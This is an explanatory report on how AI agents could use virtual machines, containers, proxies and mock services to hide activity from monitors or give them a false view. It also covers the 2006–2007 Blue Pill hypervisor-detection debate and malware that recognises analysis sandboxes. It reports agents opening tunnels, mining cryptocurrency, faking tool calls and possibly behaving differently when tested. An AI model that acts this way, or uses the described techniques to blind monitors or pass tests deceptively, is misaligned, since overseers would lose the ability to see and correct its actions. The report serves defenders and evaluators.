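# AI agents that use virtual or emulated environments to hide activity from monitors

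## What a monitor sees, and how a second environment changes it

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that carries out the actions the model chooses. The model writes a request to use a tool, the software runs the tool and returns the result, and the model picks its next step. Many agents work through a shell, a text interface for giving commands to a computer. Through a shell, an agent can read and change files, install software, contact other machines and start programs that keep running after the command has returned. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes a research environment in which agents had a shell, the programming language Python, a browser and a way to install software packages. An agent with credentials for a cloud account (an account with a company that rents out computers over the internet) can also rent more machines, copy stored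 data, or change the rules on which machines may connect to which.

An agent with this access can create new places for programs to run, beyond the one its developer set up. This complicates the work of a monitor, which is a person, program or AI model that watches an agent's activity and raises alarms. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how leading AI companies monitor the agents they use internally. Separate AI models read the agents' transcripts (records of their messages, tool calls and tool outputs) after the fact, and human reviewers examine whatever those models flag. This monitoring depends on the transcript matching what the machines did. Virtual machines, containers, proxies and stand-in services can all make the two differ, sometimes without anyone intending it.

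### Computers made of software

A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, with its own operating system. A hypervisor is software that runs virtual machines and controls their access to the hardware. The real computer is called the host, and a virtual machine running on it is called a guest. NIST, the US standards agency, describes virtualisation as a low-level software layer that lets several operating systems, even different ones, run on one host at once. In full virtualisation, the simulated hardware is complete enough to run unmodified software. Most rented cloud machines are guests, so an agent working on a server is often already inside a virtual machine.

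Emulators also imitate hardware. A hypervisor usually runs the guest's instructions directly on the real processor, whereas an emulator can translate them one by one. Translation is slower, but it allows a desktop computer to imitate a device with a quite different chip, such as a phone.

A container, which is lighter than a virtual machine, is an isolated group of processes (running programs) that shares the host's operating system kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and gives every program its access to memory, files and network connections. NIST (2017), announcing its *Application Container Security Guide*, defined containers as operating system virtualisation combined with a way of packaging software. Because containers share the host's kernel, a sensor there can observe the processes in every container on the machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and from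 the host it looks much like one large program.

A proxy receives requests and passes them on, so the two ends never connect directly. A tunnel wraps one connection inside another. A mock service answers as a real service would, normally so that programmers can test software without using the real one. For example, a mock payment service replies that a payment went through although no money has moved.

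### One command and the records it leaves

Suppose a company asks an agent how many towns are on a public list. The agent runs one shell command that downloads the list from a government website and counts the lines, giving an answer of 4,112. The agent works in a guest on a cloud provider's host, and the software that passes its tool calls to the shell runs on a separate machine belonging to the company.

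The transcript contains the text of the command and the number it returned, but not how the programs arrived at that number. The company's software writes this record outside the guest, so the company controls it. If that software ran inside the guest under the agent's user account, the agent might be able to alter the record.

More detail is available inside the guest. The kernel starts one process for the download and another for the count, and the guest's logs may record the time, the user account, the files and the address contacted, depending on what the administrators have switched on. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) collects such evidence to establish what attacks on agents did to a machine, using the extended Berkeley Packet Filter (eBPF), a Linux kernel facility for observing events with little loss of speed. Anyone with administrator rights in the guest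 can switch logging off or edit the logs, though not copies already sent to another machine. The agent often has these rights, since installing software tends to require them.

The hypervisor runs one level below the guest. It allocates the guest's processor time, memory, disk and network, and can measure its use of each. But it handles disk and network activity as blocks of data and packets. To recover "count the towns" from the guest's memory, someone would first have to work out how the guest's operating system arranges it. The cloud provider controls these measurements and normally gives customers only summaries, such as a graph of processor use, where one small download would not show up.

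A network connection log records when the guest's address contacted the website's address and how many bytes they exchanged. It doesn't include the file's name, because the traffic is encrypted. The provider's equipment can produce these logs if the customer chooses to collect them. A company that sends its traffic through its own firewall or proxy has another set of logs. The government website also keeps a log, and its operators have no connection with the agent.

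The provider also records requests to the cloud account, such as requests to create a machine or read a stored password. The towns command leaves no entry there, because a running machine can download a file without making a request to the account. The customer's administrators set how long to keep these entries and who may change the settings. Each entry identifies a credential, which several agents may share, so it may not show which agent made the request. OpenAI had this problem with an internal store of software packages, for which many of its research workloads shared a single credential.

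An outside sensor is a source of telemetry (the logs, measurements and traces that a system sends to its monitors) that the watched agent or machine does not control. Whether a log qualifies depends on the agent's permissions. The guest's log can be an outside sensor while the agent has an ordinary user account, but not once the agent gains administrator rights. Likewise, the cloud account's records are not an outside sensor if the agent holds a credential that can switch them off.

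### The same command in a second machine

Now suppose the list comes with an old counting program that needs a different operating system. The agent starts a second virtual machine inside its guest and does the work there. The transcript still contains the instruction that started the machine and any text returned through the agent's tools, but it may not contain anything else that ran inside. The outer guest's logs, which earlier showed a download and a count, now show a virtualisation program using a lot of memory.

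This is why human intruders value the technique. MITRE's *Hide Artifacts* (2020), part of a public catalogue of attackers' methods, explains that running malicious code in a virtual machine hides its traces from security tools that cannot monitor activity inside the machine. Depending on how the virtual network is set up, the traffic may also carry an address and machine name that defenders do not recognise, which makes it hard to trace to the computer it came from. But the traffic still crosses the network, and the government website still logs a visit.

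Processes inside a container share the host's kernel, so a sensor there can still observe them, but *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* explains that they are difficult to attribute to the agent. An eBPF monitor like the one used in that paper attaches to one process. When an agent uses Docker, a common container system, it sends a request to a background service, which starts the container's processes under a different parent process. A monitor that follows the agent's own process can therefore miss them, and one that watches the whole kernel has to identify which processes belong to the agent.

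### Activity out of sight, and records that are untrue

In the towns example, the monitor lost sight of the work even though nobody set out to deceive. A hidden environment is a virtual machine, container or similar place where a monitor can't see what runs. The monitor's records may all be accurate, but none of them includes what happened there.

A false view is a record, service or machine that shows a monitor something other than what happened. The monitor would have a false view if someone altered the transcript to read 5,000, or if a mock website supplied an invented list and the transcript presented the result as the government's figure. In both cases the record looks complete. A deleted log entry is a borderline case, which counts as a false view when the monitor treats the log as complete. A monitor running inside a simulated machine is the most exposed, because everything it measures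 comes through the simulation.

Whether the agent uses a hidden environment or a false view determines which integrity check can help. An integrity check tests whether an environment, or a record of it, is what it appears to be. For a hidden environment, defenders look for things they cannot account for, such as memory that no known program explains, traffic that no recorded command would have produced, or missing reports. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which tests a detector for unapproved agents on company computers, accepts that a determined person can defeat the detector by running an agent in a virtual machine or container. Its remedies, all outside the detector, are controls on the network and on virtualisation software, and an alert when a computer has sent no scan report for more than a day. The alert would not catch a false view, because a machine can send false reports on time. To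 detect a false view, the monitor has to compare its record with one from a source the agent does not control, such as the website's log in the example.

Both effects differ from escaping a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep a program or agent from affecting anything outside it. An escape extends what an agent can reach, while hiding limits what a monitor can see. An agent that has permission to start containers could hide activity in one without crossing any boundary. Much of the recent argument about agents and virtual machines concerns escape. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, says such containment "won't work" and cites a test by the security firm Trail of Bits in which an AI model's success led the tester to conclude that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot hold an agent skilled at hacking. That result is a reason not to rely on virtual machines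 for containment, but it doesn't show how often agents use them to hide activity.

Strongly isolating an agent does not by itself give anyone a record of where its traffic goes. In *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (2026), Eitan Geiger of Red Hat put the same coding agent in a small virtual machine, in a container whose traffic had to pass through a filtering proxy, and in a set-up that combined the two. Geiger then ran two attacks directly in each, without waiting for the agent to be tricked into them. The virtual machine stopped an attack on the kernel but let secret data leave, because the data went out as ordinary network traffic, which nothing at that boundary inspected. The proxy blocked the transfer but did not help against the kernel attack, because the container shared the host's kernel. Only the combination stopped both. Red Hat sells the virtual machine product, and a test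 of two attacks does not show how often either defence would fail.

### Why finding a virtual machine proves little

Developers routinely start virtual machines and containers to try software on another operating system, to keep two projects' packages from interfering, or to return a machine to a known state after a test. Researchers who study agent security use them too. For *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, the researchers installed each agent in its own virtual machine, saved a clean copy, and restored it before every attack so that the runs would be comparable. In Geiger's test, the virtual machine was there to protect other people's programs from the agent.

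Mock services are just as ordinary. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined more than 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes to a program's code) from 2025, in 2,168 software projects. Coding agents made 48,563 of them. Of the agents' commits, 23% added or changed tests, compared with 13% of the others. Among commits that added or changed tests, 36% of the agents' commits added mocks, compared with 26% of the rest. The study counts every kind of stand-in as a mock, and most are small pieces of code inside a test rather than whole imitation services. It finds mocks by their names, and a manual check of 100 commits identified this way confirmed 94. Work that an agent did without leaving its name on the commit would fall into the comparison group, so the gap between agents and people is less certain than the totals.

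Multiplying the percentages gives roughly 4,000 agent commits that added mocks. A monitor that raised an alarm at each one would have raised that many alarms over routine testing in this sample alone. Hora and Robbes worry about the quality of tests that use mocks, because such a test shows that the program works only if the mock behaves like the real service. The same point helps a monitor. A mock labelled as a mock inside a test misleads nobody about what happened, but it becomes a false view when its answers reach someone as evidence about the real service.

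MITRE's advice to defenders has the same problem. It recommends disabling built-in virtualisation where nobody needs it, blocking unapproved virtualisation software, and looking for unusual launches, such as those with the display suppressed. This is sensible for an accountant's laptop, where an unexpected virtual machine should be followed up. But a coding agent may need virtualisation to build and test software, and the machine it runs on may never have had a display. Defenders then need more specific evidence, such as whether the task called for a virtual machine and whether the virtual machine's traffic fits the task.

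### What the public record holds

Human attackers' use of virtual machines to hide activity is well documented. MITRE has listed this technique since June 2020 and names ransomware and cryptocurrency-mining malware that ran inside hidden virtual machines.

The documented cases involving AI agents are of other kinds. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported that a research team affiliated with Alibaba had caught an agent, ROME, attempting unauthorised cryptocurrency mining during training. ROME had also opened a tunnel to an outside machine. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 produced false records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained false tool calls in places,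 although OpenAI reports that no tampering it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Some of those agents also tried to replace the program they were supposed to attack with an easier one, but Wijk and colleagues never saw this succeed.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, declared a security incident after its general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic from an agent it was testing. According to Scientific American, the institute called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically instructed to. Across 122 runs with seven models, the institute counted 19 actions outside the intended scope, all in 10 runs. The published account mentions no hidden virtual machine.

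A brief search on 6 December 2026, limited to three queries across the web, news and research preprints, found no public case of an AI agent starting a hidden virtual machine on its own initiative to avoid monitoring. The closest cases are two episodes reported by OpenAI. During the July incident, agents created containers, which OpenAI presents as part of their efforts to gain wider access to systems. In May, an agent in an unrelated research workload set up a web proxy, which OpenAI has no evidence connecting to the break-in at Hugging Face. A successful case would be hard to find, because the people best placed to report it would be the ones whose monitors had missed it. GovAI knows of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published anything about their after-the-fact monitoring of agents, and judges that outsiders cannot tell from it how well the monitoring works.

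## Can a false machine be made undetectable? The hypervisor debate of 2006 and 2007

Whoever controls a hypervisor could in principle give a monitor inside the virtual machine a false view of everything, even the time. In 2006 and 2007, security researchers argued over whether any test run inside the virtual machine could detect this deception. They were concerned with malware, but an AI agent's monitor often runs in a virtual machine too, so the same question applies.

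### Moving a running system into a virtual machine

Rootkits are tools that hide malicious activity on a computer. By 2006, both rootkits and the programs that detected them had moved into the operating system kernel, where neither had a lasting advantage. To help defenders, King, Chen and colleagues (2006) took the attacker's side in *SubVirt* and built a prototype rootkit that worked one level below the kernel. It placed a hypervisor beneath an installed operating system, which then ran as a guest. The malicious programs ran in a second operating system outside that guest, so security software in the guest could search its whole virtual machine without finding them.

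The researchers tried this on Windows XP and Linux, with sample programs including a keystroke recorder and a fake website for stealing personal details. Linux took 74 seconds to restart instead of 53, and Windows took 54 instead of 23. After that, an ordinary user would have noticed little. One of the researchers used an infected machine by accident without realising it, although that was a person doing other work, not a program looking for a hypervisor.

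SubVirt needed a restart to take effect and left its files on the hard disk, so someone could find it by starting the computer from a clean disc and examining the hard disk. King and colleagues advised unplugging the machine first, because a hypervisor can make a running computer look as though it has shut down.

Joanna Rutkowska, a researcher at the security company COSEINC, designed Blue Pill to remove that weakness. She named it after the pill in the film *The Matrix* that keeps people inside a simulated world. *Subverting Vista Kernel For Fun And Profit* (Rutkowska, 2006) described a very small hypervisor that relied on virtualisation features AMD had just added to its processors. It could move a running operating system into a virtual machine without restarting it or changing the disk. It also gave the guest direct access to the real hardware, whereas SubVirt used commercial hypervisors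 whose emulated devices were easy to recognise.

*Blue Pill Prototype Creates 100% Undetectable Malware* (Naraine, 2006) made the claim famous. Rutkowska's slides make a more careful claim, that Blue Pill "should be undetectable in any practical way (when fully implemented)". Several parts, including the corrections to the guest's clock, were still listed as future work. Rutkowska took the standard from cryptography, where a good cipher stays secure even if everyone knows how it works. Rutkowska also argues in the slides that a general test for Blue Pill would prove that AMD's features did not support full virtualisation. Whether that follows depends on what full virtualisation is supposed to guarantee.

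### The 1974 definition and its two exceptions

The computer scientists Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg had answered that question in 1974, with three conditions a hypervisor must meet. Efficiency means that harmless instructions run directly on the processor. Resource control means that a guest program can change how much memory it has, or take other resources, only through the hypervisor. Equivalence means that a program behaves as it would on the real machine, with two exceptions.

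One exception is timing, because some sequences of instructions take longer when the hypervisor has to step in. The other is the availability of resources, because the hypervisor takes up space and may deny a program's request for more space. Popek and Goldberg suggested thinking of the virtual machine as a copy of a slightly smaller computer.

Their formal version makes the exceptions easy to see. They wrote the state of a machine as S = (E, M, P, R), where E is the contents of memory, M is the processor's mode (supervisor or ordinary user), P is the position of the next instruction, and R marks the part of memory in use. A function f translates each state of the real machine into a state of the virtual one. Suppose the real machine starts in S₁ and halts in S₂. The virtual machine is equivalent if, starting in f(S₁), it always halts in f(S₂). Because this condition compares final states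 and S does not contain a clock, a virtual machine can satisfy it exactly and still take fifteen times as long to run a particular instruction.

Popek and Goldberg also proved that a hypervisor can meet all three conditions if every sensitive instruction is privileged. They called an instruction sensitive if it changes the processor's mode or the memory available, or if its result depends on either. An instruction is privileged if, when an ordinary program tries to use it, the processor interrupts the program and hands control to the supervising software.

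PC processors of the early 2000s failed this test. A few sensitive instructions ran without passing control to the hypervisor, and Rutkowska's earlier program Red Pill used one of them to detect virtual machines. King and colleagues expected new features from AMD and Intel to fix this, so Rutkowska had good reason to think hypervisors would become harder to detect. But even perfect virtualisation in the 1974 sense allows differences in timing and available resources. A test based on either could detect Blue Pill without showing a flaw in AMD's design.

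### Compatible with hardware, but not identical to it

Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues (2007) argued in *Compatibility Is Not Transparency* that an undetectable hypervisor was infeasible. Keith Adams worked at VMware and Andrew Warfield at XenSource, both makers of hypervisors. The paper's argument is that such companies' customers want software to run correctly and fast, so the companies have little reason to reproduce hardware details that ordinary programs never check but a detector can.

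Some of the differences are logical, meaning that the virtual hardware returns different results from any real machine. VMware's product always imitated the same Intel chipset, so a guest could have two AMD processors and 8 GB of memory on an Intel motherboard from the 1990s, a combination never sold in a real computer. Blue Pill avoided most of this by leaving the real devices in place. Garfinkel and colleagues replied that direct access to devices exposes the hypervisor, because a device can write to memory by itself. To protect itself, the hypervisor would have to check what each device was doing, which requires a detailed model of the device.

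A hypervisor also must use some of the machine's resources. SubVirt's Windows version took about 100 MB of memory from the guest on a computer with 256 MB. Blue Pill was far smaller, but even a small hypervisor leaves traces in the processor's translation lookaside buffer, which stores recently used translations between a program's memory addresses and physical ones. Garfinkel and colleagues wrote a tool that estimates the size of this buffer twice, the second time while triggering operations that a hypervisor has to handle. If a hypervisor is running, its entries take up space and the buffer appears smaller the second time.

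Timing differences are harder to remove than a simple slowdown. Reading a device's register might take 100 processor cycles on real hardware but only one under a hypervisor, if the imitation register is in fast memory. Other memory accesses can take up to a thousand times longer than usual. A convincing imitation would have to keep every delay in proportion to the others. At the extreme, this means simulating the whole computer cycle by cycle. The paper cites a simulator that did this about 25,000 times more slowly than real hardware, a rate at which one second of work takes almost seven hours.

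The argument covers only hypervisors that try to look like hardware, and explicitly excludes those that recognise a detector and change its results. Such interference requires knowing the detector in advance, but SubVirt included a countermeasure of this kind against Red Pill. A new test is therefore more useful to a defender than one the attacker has already studied.

### Timing an operation from outside

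As an illustration, an operation might take 100 cycles on real hardware and 1,500 under a hypervisor. On a processor that runs 3 billion cycles a second, repeating the operation 1,000 times would take 0.033 milliseconds (100,000 cycles) on hardware and 0.5 milliseconds (1,500,000 cycles) under the hypervisor.

If the detector measures this with the processor's own cycle counter, the hypervisor can subtract 1,400 cycles for each repetition. The detector then reads 100,000 cycles, as it would on a clean machine. Ptacek, Goldsmith and Lawson (2007) had the same problem with a much larger gap. In their slides, they give about 200 cycles on a clean machine and about 40,000 under a hidden hypervisor, and explain that the hypervisor controls the counter.

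The subtraction changes the reading, but a clock outside the machine still measures half a millisecond, and the hypervisor cannot recover the processor time it used. King and colleagues gave the user's wristwatch as an example of a clock the hypervisor cannot alter.

Outside clocks are much less precise, however. Invisible Things Lab (2007), a company that Rutkowska founded after Blue Pill's debut, put the resolution of a clock read over a network at 10 milliseconds, which is far too coarse to show a gap of half a millisecond. The remedy is to repeat the operation more often:

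| Repetitions | On hardware | Under the hypervisor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.033 ms | 0.5 ms | 0.47 ms |
| 1,000,000 | 33 ms | 500 ms | 467 ms |
| 1,000,000,000 | 33 s | 500 s | 467 s |

After a million repetitions, the difference between the two machines is easy to measure with the network clock, and after a billion it can be measured with a wristwatch. The messages carrying the time need protection because they reach the detector through the suspect machine's network connection. The detector also needs a reference time for the operation, which must come from a clean machine with the same processor.

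King and colleagues describe an earlier system, Pioneer, that used a separate computer to time the suspect machine while it calculated a checksum, a number computed from the contents of a program. Pioneer's designers made the calculation as fast as they could on that processor, but they included instructions that a hypervisor would have to handle itself, so the calculation took longer in a virtual machine.

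Correcting the local clocks can even make a hypervisor easier to detect from outside. Garfinkel and colleagues point out that each correction takes time, which widens the gap between inside and outside clocks. They add that almost any contact with the outside world can serve as a clock, even the intervals between incoming data packets.

A detector can sometimes manage without an outside clock by timing one part of the processor against another. One part repeats an operation that the hypervisor has to handle, while the other counts steps that run without interruption. The hypervisor cannot defeat this test by adjusting a counter, and Invisible Things Lab admitted that it had no good answer to tests of this kind. The detector therefore needs some measure of time that the hypervisor does not control, and an outside clock is the most obvious one.

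In 2006, Rutkowska objected that timing checks with an external stopwatch were impractical, giving the example of a company that had to check 1,000 computers several times a day. A network clock makes this more practical, but the repeated operations still use processor time that the company wants for other work.

### A challenge that never became a contest

On 27 June 2007 Thomas Ptacek publicly challenged Rutkowska to a test at that summer's Black Hat security conference. He was joined by Nate Lawson, Peter Ferrie and Dino Dai Zovi, who had built a similar hypervisor rootkit for Intel processors. Slashdot's *Rutkowska Faces 'Blue Pill' Rootkit Challenge* (2007) quoted the terms. The challengers would run their detector on two laptops, one with Blue Pill installed, and say which was infected. If they got it wrong, Rutkowska could keep the laptop.

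Virus Bulletin's *Challenge Blue Pill* (2007) reported that Rutkowska accepted the challenge on conditions. Rutkowska reasonably objected that two laptops were too few, because a coin toss would pick the infected one half the time. Rutkowska also wanted the challengers to pay two people $200 an hour for six months to turn the prototype into a finished rootkit. According to eWeek, Rutkowska put the cost at $384,000 and Lawson put it at $416,000. These figures match 24 and 26 forty-hour weeks for two people.

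Ptacek took Rutkowska's request for funding as an admission that the existing Blue Pill was detectable, an interpretation she rejected. The challengers had written their detector in about a month, and Ptacek claimed a "16-to-1 advantage" in the arms race. Rutkowska had asked them to fund twelve person-months of work, which would make the ratio 12 to 1. Both ratios compare the effort needed to write the two programs and don't measure how often the detector would have been right.

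Errata Security's *The Purple Pill?* (2007) argued that the bet, a test on two laptops, could not have settled Rutkowska's claim. She had already accepted that someone could detect Blue Pill in a laboratory, but claimed that security companies would not be able to sell a product that did so.

The contest never took place. Softpedia's *Not even the Blue Pill* reported that the two sides could not agree on terms, but Ferrie said Rutkowska had declined. The two sides gave rival talks at Black Hat on 1 August instead. Rutkowska told eWeek that the challengers' methods did not work when tried as described. *Time to Take Your Blue Pill* (Vaas, 2007) reported that she released a rewritten Blue Pill for public download the same day.

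In its own slides, Invisible Things Lab conceded that "Nothing is 100% undetectable" and that Blue Pill had no general way to falsify an external clock. It also found that the test based on the translation buffer, which had failed in its simple form, should reveal a hypervisor once corrected for the specific processor. But the slides also describe ways to avoid detection during a test, even one timed by an external clock, so a negative result would not prove that a machine had no hypervisor. Because no contest took place, nobody measured how often the detectors missed a hypervisor or raised a false alarm.

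### Whose hypervisor?

Rutkowska's better reply was that finding a hypervisor is different from finding malware. Virtualisation was spreading, and Rutkowska told eWeek that a general hypervisor detector is "completely pointless" on a machine that is meant to be virtual. Securosis, a security research firm, thought both sides were working on the wrong problem.

Suppose, for example, that a company has 1,000 physical servers, none of which should have a hypervisor, and an intruder has hidden one under a single server. A perfect hypervisor detector raises one correct alarm. Now suppose that 900 of the servers run under hypervisors by design, and the intruder's hypervisor is under one of those. The detector raises 900 alarms, 899 of them for legitimate hypervisors. If every server is a rented virtual machine, the detector raises an alarm for every one, so the company learns nothing from the alarms.

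This undercuts one of the arguments in *Compatibility Is Not Transparency*. Garfinkel and colleagues saw little reason for an attacker to use a hypervisor rootkit, because the defender then only has to find a hypervisor, instead of working out whether the most trusted software on the machine is compromised, which is very hard. But that is only true of a machine that shouldn't have a hypervisor. On a virtual server, the defender still has to work out whether the trusted software is compromised. Garfinkel and colleagues themselves predicted that virtualisation would become ubiquitous, and welcomed this because malware that avoids virtual machines would then miss many of its targets.

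King and colleagues had already warned that ordinary hypervisors would not end the threat. An intruder could insert another hypervisor between the legitimate one and the guest's operating system, and this might even be easier than on a physical machine, because virtual hardware is simpler. Popek and Goldberg had proved in 1974 that a hypervisor that does not depend on timing can run under a copy of itself, to a depth limited only by memory. A second layer adds its own delays, but a detector would need to know the legitimate hypervisor's normal timing on that particular hardware to notice them. Danny Allan of the security company Watchfire told eWeek that such detection was very specific to its environment and would stop working when processors changed.

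The party that controls the lowest layer has the advantage, since it can inspect or restrict everything above. On a rented server, that party is the cloud provider. An agent with administrator rights in a guest might be able to insert a hypervisor beneath the guest's operating system and any monitor running there. That hypervisor would still run above the provider's, unless the agent also escaped from the guest. The provider could in principle find the extra layer, though the customer's monitor might not.

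A defender therefore needs to know who supplied each hypervisor and whether anyone has altered it. In her 2006 slides, Rutkowska had asked how an operating system with a built-in hypervisor should decide which others to allow. Garfinkel and colleagues endorsed using a small hypervisor that refuses to load any other without a valid digital signature, an idea they credited to the SubVirt researchers. King and colleagues built a related defence that checks signatures before allowing changes to the software that starts a computer.

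By 2008 the research had moved on to legitimate hypervisors. *Preventing and Detecting Xen Hypervisor Subversions* (Rutkowska and Wojtczuk, 2008) examined how to protect Xen, a widely used hypervisor, how that protection fails, and how to check Xen's integrity. A guest cannot check integrity by querying the hypervisor's name and version, because an altered hypervisor can return the expected values. The evidence has to come from a layer the hypervisor does not control, such as hardware that signs a record of the software the machine has loaded.

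## Malware and AI models that recognise a test environment

In malware analysis, unlike in the hypervisor debate, the defender builds the false machine and the attacker tries to recognise it. Analysts receive thousands of new programs a day, too many to study by hand, so they run each one in a sandbox, usually a virtual machine or an emulator that records what the program does. A malicious program that recognises the sandbox can behave harmlessly there and attack only on a victim's machine.

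The record of such a run is accurate and complete, but an analyst may wrongly assume that the program behaves the same way elsewhere. Developers can make the same mistake when they judge an AI agent by its behaviour in simulated settings.

### Clues that a machine is a sandbox

MITRE's *Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion* (2019) describes several broad ways malware avoids analysis. It may look for traces of virtual hardware or monitoring software, or for signs of a person, since nobody types or opens documents in an automated sandbox. It may also run timing tests like those meant to expose Blue Pill, or simply wait, since a sandbox often watches each program for only a few minutes. *Malware Dynamic Analysis Evasion Techniques*, a 2018 survey, found that malware relied mainly on recognising known characteristics of the sandbox, and that checks for a human user were a newer trend.

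MITRE warns that preventive controls cannot easily stop malware from recognising a test environment, because the malware uses ordinary system features. Many harmless programs also check what hardware they are running on.

Some malware exits when it recognises a sandbox. Raspberry Robin, one of the programs MITRE lists, carries both a real payload (the part that does harm) and a fake one. It delivers the real one only if it finds no sign of a virtual machine. An analyst who finds the fake one may think the analysis is complete.

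### How much malware holds back

*Towards an Understanding of Anti-virtualization and Anti-debugging Behavior in Modern Malware* (Chen, Andersen and colleagues, 2008) tested 6,900 malware samples on an ordinary computer, in a virtual machine, and on an ordinary computer with a debugger (a tool for pausing and inspecting a running program) attached. Each run lasted two minutes, with almost all network traffic blocked. The researchers excluded samples with missing data and those that did nothing malicious on the ordinary computer, which left 6,222.

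In the virtual machine, 95.3% of the malware samples behaved as they had on the ordinary computer, and about 4% did less harm or crashed. With the debugger, about 40% did less harm. Evasion may have been more common among widespread malware. Of 101 samples that also appeared in a log of attacks on decoy computers, 20 did less harm in a virtual machine, and those 20 accounted for 17% of the logged attacks.

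Chen and colleagues also tried to exploit this caution by making ordinary computers look like monitored ones, so that evasive malware would leave them alone. The spread of virtual machines has probably weakened that defence. *Spotless Sandboxes* (Miramirkhani, Appini and colleagues, 2017) reports that fewer malicious programs were relying on virtual machine detection by then, because a virtual machine could be as valuable a target as a physical one.

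### Comparing behaviour across machines

A defender can look for evasion without knowing which clue a program uses, by running the program in a sandbox and on another machine and checking whether its behaviour differs. However, behaviour also differs for reasons unrelated to evasion.

In *Efficient Detection of Split Personalities in Malware*, Balzarotti, Cova and colleagues (2010) took ten malware samples known to contain no check for virtual machines and ran each in two environments with identical copies of Windows. Five behaved differently, so a simple comparison would have wrongly identified half of the samples as evasive. They criticised the 2008 study on these grounds because it had also compared separate runs. Chance is an unlikely explanation for that study's debugger result, though, because 2,481 samples did less harm with the debugger and only 28 seemed to do more. Some of the 2,481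 may have malfunctioned rather than hidden anything.

To remedy this, Balzarotti and colleagues recorded each system call (a program's request to the kernel) and the kernel's response on a reference machine, then replayed those responses to the sample in the second environment. With the same inputs, a program without checks should make the same calls in both environments, and all ten now did. They also added six known virtual machine checks, one at a time, to a piece of malware, and their tool flagged every version. But both environments in these tests were virtual, so a program that recognised both could have gone unnoticed.

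Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel (2014), in *BareCloud*, used a physical machine as the reference. Their method had five steps:

1. They installed the same basic software on the physical machine and in three analysis environments: an emulator, a virtual machine and Ether, a hypervisor-based system designed to be hard to detect.
2. They started each sample everywhere at the same time and gave identical answers to its requests for internet addresses, so that a changeable server would not create a false difference.
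3. They recorded the lasting changes. For the physical machine, they compared the disk before and after the run and captured network traffic on the wire, with no monitoring software on the machine itself.
4. They removed the changes that Windows makes on its own, which they had measured by running a program that does nothing.
5. They scored how far the record from each analysis environment differed from the physical machine's.

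The scoring allows for some randomness. It compares two records at several levels, starting with the kind of thing changed, such as a file or a network connection, and moving on to its name and what happened to it. At each level, the similarity is the number of entries in both records divided by the number in either, counting only entries whose higher levels matched. A file with a random name therefore still counts as a partial match. The distance d between two records is 1 minus the average similarity, and the three distances give a single score:

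D = √((d₁² + d₂² + d₃²) / 3)

A score of 0 means that the sample behaved the same everywhere, and 1 means that it behaved completely differently in all three analysis environments from how it behaved on the physical machine. To choose a threshold, Kirat and colleagues used 111 samples that they had confirmed by hand as evasive and 119 that were not. At a threshold of 0.84, the method raised no false alarms but caught only 40% of the evasive samples. This is partly because a sample that behaves completely differently in two environments and normally in the third scores √(2/3), or about 0.82, which is just under the threshold.

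Kirat and colleagues applied that threshold to 110,005 samples and flagged 5,835 (5.3%), of which 2,530 made lasting changes only on the physical machine. The 5.3% does not measure how common evasion was, because they had favoured samples likely to be sensitive to their environment, the threshold missed most known cases, and they did not know which samples in this larger set were evasive. In Ether, 78% of the flagged samples made no lasting changes, a poor result for a system meant to be transparent to malware. Some samples recognised its emulated devices and others its delays. Garfinkel and colleagues had described both weaknesses in 2007.

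### What agreement leaves open

If a program behaves differently between runs, something about the environment or the run affected it. The difference is good evidence of evasion once the analyst has ruled out chance, missing software and different server responses.

Matching behaviour on every machine is weaker evidence than a difference. The program may be harmless, but it may also have recognised every machine as a test, waited until the test was over, or needed a trigger that never came. Kirat and colleagues accept that BareCloud cannot handle malware that stalls for long enough. BareCloud's physical machine also has no human user, so a program that checks for one could still recognise the test.

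Physical machines have another weakness, which Miramirkhani and colleagues call a lack of "wear and tear". Analysts restore a sandbox to a clean state after each sample, so it never builds up the traces that a computer gains through months of use. The researchers measured such traces on 270 people's computers, in sandboxes from 16 sources and on 22 fresh installations. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the people's computers from the rest. On 98 systems not used in training, half of them sandboxes, it was correct 92.86% of the time, misclassifying two sandboxes as people's computers and five people's computers as sandboxes.

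Faking a few traces would not solve the problem, because the classifier's accuracy stayed above 90% after the researchers removed the 20 most useful traces. But the classifier might do worse on an unfamiliar sandbox, because the training and test data shared sources and about half of the sandbox measurements came from one search engine's systems.

Observing malware on one real computer is also not enough to know how it behaves on all others. *When Malware Changed Its Mind*, a 2023 talk, used data from 5.6 million computers to show that malware's behaviour varies between machines and over time.

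### The case for treating AI agents the same way

*Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) applies this history to AI evaluation. It argues that an agent could learn to behave differently during tests when it works over many steps, can examine its surroundings through tools, and gains some advantage from appearing safe, such as being deployed.

An agent also has more clues than malware does about whether it is being tested. The wording of the task, the arrangement of the files and the replies from its tools can all indicate whether its actions have real consequences. Aonzo and colleagues argue that the agent needs only one bit of information, test or no test, which a neural network can infer by combining many weak clues. They support the argument with earlier experiments and the history of malware, but report no new experiments.

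They recommend that evaluators first list what an agent can observe and what it might gain by acting on it, then run the same tasks in several versions of the test environment and report the worst result. This resembles BareCloud's comparison and, like it, can miss hidden behaviour if the agent recognises every version as a test.

Another recommendation is "shadow execution", in which the agent uses services like those in real work, while irreversible actions wait for approval or go to a mock service that does nothing. Evaluators compare its behaviour there with its behaviour in the standard test. The method depends on the agent not noticing that its actions have no effect.

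Aonzo and colleagues also advise treating repeated checks of the system, its timing or its tools as a warning sign, and limiting the agent's access. Coding agents could trigger many false alarms, because they need to know what system they are working on. Finally, Aonzo and colleagues recommend repeating the tests at unpredictable times after deployment, when the agent has real work to do.

### How often models mention a test

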